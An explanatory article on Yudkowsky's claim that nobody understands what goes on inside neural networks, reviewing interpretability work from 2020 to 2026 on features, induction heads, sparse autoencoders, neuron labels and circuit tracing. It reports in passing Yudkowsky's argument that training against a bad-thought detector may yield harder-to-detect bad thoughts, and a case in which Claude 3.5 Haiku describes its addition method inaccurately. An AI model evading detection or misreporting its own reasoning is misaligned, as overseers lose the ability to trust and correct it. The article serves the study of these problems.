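# Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows what goes on inside neural networks, and what interpretability research has found since

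## What does the claim say, and what could be seen inside a network in 2022?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by an automatic training process, rather than from code a person wrote. Language models such as GPT-3 are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by the computations inside it, roughly as a programmer might work out what a program does from its machine code alone. It interests people who worry about AI safety because a model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and examining its internal computations might help them predict that behaviour better.

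Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, is one of the field's best-known doubters. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to kill everyone if companies build it on the present course. Item 25 opens the part about interpretability. In the edited copy that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, keeps online, he writes that we have "no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices" that make up a network. He adds that graphs of where a model is focusing its attention do not help if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

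A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. "Inscrutable" needs more explanation because the numbers aren't hidden.

### Numbers that anyone can read

The basic working part of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, and receives the inputs 2 and 1. Its sum is

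2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) + 0.2 = 0.2

and since 0.2 is positive, the neuron's output is 0.2. With a second input of 2 instead of 1 the sum would be −0.8, and the output 0. The weights and the bias stay the same once training ends. The output is an activation, a number that the network computes while processing one particular input.

Anyone with a copy of the network can print these numbers and check the sum on paper, but they can't tell from the sum what the neuron is for. An output of 0.2 might indicate a curved edge in a photograph, a French word, or a slight presence of several unrelated things. To find out, one has to know what the inputs represent and what later neurons do with the output, and those neurons are hard to interpret for the same reason. Networks arrange neurons in layers, each working on the output of earlier ones, and the "matrices" of item 25 are tables of these layers' weights.

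Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that list and adds its result back in. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Layers of neurons, called MLP layers, work on each token's list separately. Between them are layers of attention heads, which carry information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of a later one. After the final layer (GPT-3 has 96), the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

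### Four readings of one sentence

Readers have taken item 25 to mean quite different things, and the evidence bears on each of them differently.

- **Nobody understands anything inside a network.** This is the literal sense of "no idea", and one well-understood circuit is enough to refute it.
- **Nobody understands a whole model.** A hundred well-understood circuits would leave this standing if they covered a small part of what the model does.
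- **No existing tool can tell whether a model is planning to kill people.** This could be true even of a model that researchers understood fairly well in other respects, and could in principle be false of one they mostly did not understand.
- **No tool ever could.** Yudkowsky does not write this.

The item's second sentence suggests that the question about plans is the one Yudkowsky cares about. The item also describes what was known in 2022, so later work can put it out of date. Near the start of the same essay, he says he is not calling any of the difficulties it lists impossible for human science to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His complaint is about problems that people are "not on course to solve in practice in time", when the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again.

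He also did not think that knowing what goes on inside a network would be enough. In item 26 he argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us does not let anyone build a stronger system that isn't. In item 27 he warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In item 33 he says the contents of the matrices are probably so alien that they would not translate into human thinking even if people could see them.

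### What researchers had worked out by June 2022

Read literally, the claim was already wrong in March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in image networks, chiefly InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they proposed that networks consist of features, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the third.

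Their most thorough example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. When the researchers generated images to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that made one neuron fire, that neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. The weights were also consistent with curve detection. Each curve detector had positive weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, arranged along the line of the curve, and negative weights from detectors at opposing angles. The team then set the weights by hand, using only their own account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. Few later results in the field have had to pass such a demanding test. A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detected dog heads. It had separate pathways for heads facing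 left and right, which inhibited each other before the network merged them.

The same network also contained a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers would reexamine this neuron in 2026. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. They suspected that networks mix features to store more of them than they have neurons, which they called superposition. Despite their detailed findings, they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

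Language models needed different methods, because image networks have nothing like an attention head. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, began with toy transformers that had one or two layers of attention and no MLP layers at all. Their central observation was that a head does two separable things. Leaving out some detail, what a head adds to the residual stream of token *i* is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W xⱼ)

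where xⱼ is the residual stream of token *j*, the number Aᵢⱼ is how much token *i* draws from token *j*, and the matrix W determines what the head takes from there and in what form it writes it down. An attention map, the kind of graph that Yudkowsky mentions, is a picture of A and leaves W out. One and the same map could belong to a head that copies a whole word or to one that passes on only its tense or gender. The picture can also exaggerate. Heads that find nothing to match often put their attention on the first token of the text, where they pick up almost nothing, so a strong line on the map may stand for no real traffic. On this point the people who were drawing attention maps and the man who was complaining about them largely agreed.

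For a transformer with a single attention layer, the team could multiply the weights out into tables that show how pairs of tokens raise or lower the probability of a third. The tables also explained some of the model's mistakes. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because it stores the two halves of each pattern separately. But for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The team compared their understanding of the model to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database. They fully understood the algorithm, but it contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

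With two layers, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The main result is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, the head predicts B when A appears again. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat".

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the residual stream of the token after it. The list at B now holds B and also a record that A came just before.
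2. At the second A, a head in the next layer compares the current token with those records. The position of B matches, because its record is A.
3. This second head copies B from that position and raises the probability that B comes next.

The mechanism works whatever A and B are, even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English is useless. Attention maps miss part of this mechanism. The map of the first-layer head shows that each token draws on the token before it, but doesn't show that the second head depends on the first.

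In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching off the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

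Later experiments have partly filled that gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task when researchers switched off all their induction heads, but switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was helping. Researchers also understand better how training produces the circuit, at least in a simplified setting. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves for a minimal task and a modified transformer that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and finds that only 3 of them account for the appearance of an induction head.

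So some people understood small parts of these networks fairly well. Elhage and colleagues had made little headway with MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They estimated that their approach could explain less than a third of the parameters, because many attention heads interact with those layers. The best-understood circuit in any language model completed repeated phrases, a much simpler task than planning.

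### The replies of 2022 and the book of 2025

Paul Christiano, who then led the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, answered the essay within two weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability", both about how much researchers could understand and about what they could do with that understanding, and mostly ignorant of the current state of the field. He agreed that the problem seemed hard and that many people were too optimistic about it, and wrote that he might have sympathised with the same claims if Yudkowsky had made them with moderate confidence. He objected more broadly that Yudkowsky moves from "this technique does not solve the problem" to "research on this technique will not help", although future researchers get to choose how to make it work. He thought it very unclear whether AI systems would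 have alien minds, since a system that learns by predicting people may pick up much of how they think.

Christiano's quarrel was thus with a forecast. He did not say that anyone in 2022 could read a model's plans.

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, with anonymous comments from eight members of DeepMind's safety staff, who spoke for themselves. The post summarizes item 25 as "Real interpretability is out of reach", which is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. All eight had read his original list, but some worked from the summaries when commenting. Still, none of the four people who commented on the item rejected it. One agreed, adding that the field had come further than they expected in 2017 but was still far from understanding most of what happens inside networks. Two mostly agreed, though one of them called the item misleading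 because people would plausibly do better in future. The fourth was unsure whether better understanding would arrive in time.

The commenters disagreed more about the neighbouring items. All four comments on item 26 mostly accepted it, but one person pointed out that conclusive evidence of an existing prototype trying to kill people would "massively" change the debate about the risk. On item 27, one objected that training against a detector might produce either a deceptive model or an aligned one, and that Yudkowsky writes as if only a deceptive one could result. Comments on item 33 ranged from agreement to disagreement, with the dissenter arguing that different minds studying the same world would probably arrive at similar concepts.

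In 2025, people who build the models were still saying much the same thing. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that year that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why a generative system picks one word over another when it summarises a text. The qualifier makes his claim easier to defend than item 25, because it allows for the general and partial knowledge that Anthropic's researchers had published.

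Yudkowsky's wording has moved in that direction too. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter describes AI systems as grown and not crafted. In an online supplement to that chapter, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they call efforts to understand the insides of AIs "still in their infancy" and liken interpretability researchers to biochemists. They guess that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1 percent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 percent as much funding. They also distinguish what an AI is thinking from why it thinks that, which item 25 does not. They write that researchers mostly study activations, which bear on the first question, and that the second question is about the weights and is harder to answer.

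## Into what parts can a network's computation be divided?

To explain a network piece by piece, researchers first have to decide what the pieces are. Polysemantic neurons, such as the one for cats and cars, made the neuron look like a poor choice, even though it is the obvious one. Olah and colleagues suspected in 2020 that superposition was the cause of such neurons. In September 2022, three months after Yudkowsky's essay, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks store features in superposition, and worked out when doing so is useful.

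### Two features in one number

Their model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

The matrix W compresses the features, and Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reconstructs them. The smallest interesting case stores two features in one number. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The stored number is x₁ − x₂.

| Features present | Input | Stored number | Before the ReLU | Output |
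|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the negative value in the other's place to zero. When both are present, they cancel, and the network loses both. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. A network that reserved the number for the first feature would lose the second whenever it appeared, which is once in 100 inputs. More generally, if each feature is present with probability p, the average squared error is 2p² with sharing and p without it. In this example, sharing therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at 1 percent the error is fifty times smaller.

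A list of n numbers has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but when n is large, it has very many that are nearly at right angles. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts, though "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple". It also describes one of Anthropic's toy networks, which had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

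If large models do the same, researchers will not find the features by studying neurons one at a time. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* lists two responses: extract the features from the compressed activations, or design networks that have less reason to compress. Most of the field chose extraction. However, the toy models showed only what networks can do under pressure to compress, which leaves open whether the neurons of a large language model are under that pressure.

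### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. Researchers record a model's activations x on a large amount of text and train a second, much simpler network to rewrite each x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder turns the activations into a list f, usually much longer than x, in which each entry gives the strength of one feature. Every feature also has a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them up to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to make this quantity small:

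‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalises the use of features, and λ sets how heavily.

Without the penalty, a large dictionary could rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways. In the example above, where the network stores a single number, suppose the dictionary has two features with directions +1 and −1. A stored 1 could come from f = (1, 0), but also from f = (2, 1), since 2 − 1 = 1. The penalty is λ for (1, 0) and 3λ for (2, 1), so training favours (1, 0), which is correct. But when both features were present, the stored number was 0, and no autoencoder can recover the features from that.

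Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label for it.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They obtained more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. On their 14-point interpretability scale, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. Anthropic wrote when announcing the work that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

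Researchers scaled up dictionary learning quickly. In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features for the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model started describing itself as the bridge. This result matters more than the feature's label because it shows that the feature's direction in the activations affects what the model does. The next month Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

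Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* presents the method as a way to work out, "to some limited degree", what models are thinking. It opens with what it calls a fundamental problem for AI safety, that "nobody understands how large language models work".

### What the autoencoders get wrong

The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals. The difference, called the error term, is a part of the model's state that no feature in the dictionary represents, and researchers have had trouble interpreting it.

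To find out how much the error matters, researchers can feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the model and measure its loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a language model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was an extrapolation from general trends in how loss falls with computing power, but Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's study, basically agreed with it. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4 was about a tenth. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may worsen the model's performance further.

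Published scores had hidden the problem. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 10 if researchers set a layer's activations to zero and to 2.2 if they insert the autoencoder. By a common measure, the autoencoder has "recovered" 97.5 percent of the loss. But once a model is good, each further small improvement takes a great deal of training, so lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2 can take most of the computing power used to train the model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the point but thought it was hard to convert differences in loss into computing power well. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

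The dictionaries also have no natural size. As researchers enlarge them, features split. In the 2023 work, a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, became three, one of them mostly for digits. Neither version is obviously the one the model uses. In a related defect called absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. A feature for words that start with S might fire on nearly all of them but not on "short", if "short" has its own feature. A researcher who trusted the label would then draw the wrong conclusion when the feature didn't fire.

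In practice, simpler methods trained on labelled examples often beat autoencoders at detecting or steering particular behaviours. Detecting harmful intent was one of the tasks on which autoencoders disappointed. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on them directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach pragmatic interpretability.

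### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers", a model should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by their estimated influence on this choice. They then left the top-ranked neurons unchanged and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve its preference almost perfectly on new sentences, and setting those 200 to their averages nearly destroyed it.

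The circuit made of neurons is about as compact as one made of autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured an MLP layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons before that sum shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons also have no error term, since they are the model's own parts. The test was narrow, though. Because it holds the other neurons at their average, it can identify the neurons that separate singular from plural, but it can't explain how the model produces a verb there at all.

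The claim reached a much wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that he and his colleagues had misread their original evidence. In the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to "We were looking at it wrong" (MIT Technology Review, 19 October 2026), which Newsroom America summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

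A shared element of this kind is easy to find after the fact for almost any two pictures. Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a bigger network had several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of space forced networks to combine unrelated things, the small versions should have had many neurons that did so.

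In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

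It is hard to say how much of this change comes from better models and tools and how much from a looser idea of "one job". Cammarata admits that the number depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. His neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Another neuron grew from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He considers these extensions of a single job and asks readers to treat the score as a rough guide.

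Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire's technical paper followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLP layers into many small blocks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied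 and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model, given the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Predicted activations, put in place of the neuron's real ones where it fires strongly, repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

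The comparison with random text is an easy test. One of the paper's neurons fires on Colorado, and even a description as vague as "American places" would pick out most passages about Colorado from a random pile. Predicting activations token by token is much harder, and on that test the descriptions left more than a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, such as the Colorado neuron, which has a rare second use for tornadoes.

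The 2.9 percent figure also needs care because Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here, that a small rise in loss can hide a large fall in capability. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the one that is active for every token. Other models are also less sparse. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons per token and the largest 21.5 percent, against 7.8 percent in Goodfire's experiment. Although the share fell as models grew, the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

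In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds one fixed direction, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these directions with the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words a direction makes more likely, and checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer.

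This figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, as one of their examples shows. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the neuron for cats and cars. But in both cases it adds "John", so judged by its output it has a single job.

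Language models still have superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions, and all of them write to that stream, so they must share directions there even if each neuron writes only one thing. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, Anthropic was addressing a real problem when it trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, and neurons can still be readable.

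### What a label leaves out

According to *Media Monitor*, the MIT Technology Review article also included objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

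Potts's complaint about evidence is somewhat weaker now, since the November experiments came after it, but Hilton's complaint is not. Hilton's 0.01 percent looks more like a rough judgement than a measurement. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent because Cammarata counts the neurons whose function a person can name, while Hilton is judging how much of the model's computation anyone can explain.

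Labeling neurons is far from explaining how they produce an answer together. Goodfire's experiment kept 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, that makes 12,800 neurons per token, and about 82 million pairs of them. Each neuron may have a good label, but the answer depends on which neurons strengthen or suppress which others, and on what the attention heads bring in from earlier tokens. Neuron labels don't cover attention heads. Elhage and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in 2021, even in a model with one layer.

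*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already provided a description of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In automated scoring, these descriptions did similarly to a human expert's. Two of the same researchers were on Arora's team, which still had to search for the 200 neurons behind one rule of grammar. The automated description of when the "John" neuron fires does not mention John. Curve detectors passed a stricter test in 2020, when researchers rebuilt them by hand.

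Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters. But as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders can't know whether the techniques also work on laboratories' own models, because the architectures of those models are secret.

Even a perfect set of labels would not answer Yudkowsky's question about plans. A neuron labelled "poison" could be active when a model summarises a detective novel, lists the cleaning products a parent should lock away, or plans a murder. The label is the same in all three cases, so researchers would have to follow what the model does with the concept to tell them apart.

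## Can researchers follow how a model reaches an answer?

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following concepts through a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

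### From a prompt to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model. It doesn't describe how an MLP layer turns the activations that enter it into the ones that leave it, and that is the step researchers need if they want to connect features to each other. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a tool for this, the transcoder. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce the layer's output using only a few active features. Circuit tracing extends the idea to a whole model:

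1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the MLP layers together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. They build a replacement model for one prompt. The transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers, while the attention patterns stay exactly as they were when the real model read that prompt. Error terms supply whatever the transcoder got wrong.
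3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. Because attention is fixed, these effects simply add up.
4. They prune the result, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings.
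5. They test the graph on the real model. If they suppress a group of features, the later features and the output should change as the graph predicts.

In the third step, a feature with activation a contributes a × w to a later feature it connects to with strength w. For example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 that connects to a "say Austin" feature with strength 0.5 contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and everything else contributes −0.5, the total is 2.5, and the "say Austin" feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions.

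The last step is essential because the error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives the same output as the real one on that prompt, however badly the transcoder imitates the layers. This match is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism.

### The state between Dallas and Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

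Lindsey and colleagues found that the model reaches "Austin" both by a two-step route through Texas and by a direct connection from Dallas. On the two-step route in their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To test the middle step, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, noted which features represented California, and put those in place of the Texas features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain.

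### Two ways of adding at once

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One set approximates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still roughly the right size, and its last digit was the one you get by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

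The model also used the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Addition is also an unusually good test of labels, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example passages alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding 6 and 9. Similar mistakes would be harder to catch in a feature for refusing requests, because nobody can test every possible request.

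The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

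### A rhyme chosen in advance

The couplet is the case closest to Yudkowsky's question because it concerns planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. It produces one token at a time, so they expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme.

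Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, since a comparison is one way to lead up to "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

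This is planning in a fairly ordinary sense. The model represented two possible endings, selected one, and chose earlier words that led to it. Researchers saw the plan before the model carried it out, and changed the outcome by changing the plan. Item 25 is therefore wrong if it means that no plan inside a network could ever be visible.

But the plan covered seven words, and its goal was a single word that happened to have its own feature. A plan to kill people would concern events outside the text. It might develop over thousands of separate outputs, depend on what other people did, and have no equivalent of the line break, a single token where researchers know to look. The researchers also knew roughly what they would find in the couplet, because the line had to rhyme, and they could check by letting the model finish it.

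Failing to find a plan is harder to interpret than finding one. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The team couldn't tell from the graphs which explanation was right. Researchers would need to tell them apart to check whether a model is planning to kill people.

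### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even there they explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of the problem is that transcoders imitate a model imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues ran one in an 18-layer research model without the error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's 50 percent of the time. The test left out easy tokens, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text. But the transcoder for Haiku was less accurate, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

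In one example, someone asked Haiku for a program to steal passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but the researchers could not trace what led it to refuse because the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words.

Attention is a bigger gap. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the first "Sally" made the second more likely, but not how the model matched one "Aunt" with the other. That matching is the interesting part of an induction head, and Elhage and colleagues had explained it in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues concede that omitting it is a kind of regression. Similarly, when the model picks 1945 from a list of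 possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model identified the correct option.

The interventions on the real model are also fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually suppress whole groups of features, at whichever layers give the largest effect, and check whether other features rise or fall as expected. In a more systematic comparison, they switched off one feature in a pair and measured the effect on the other. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

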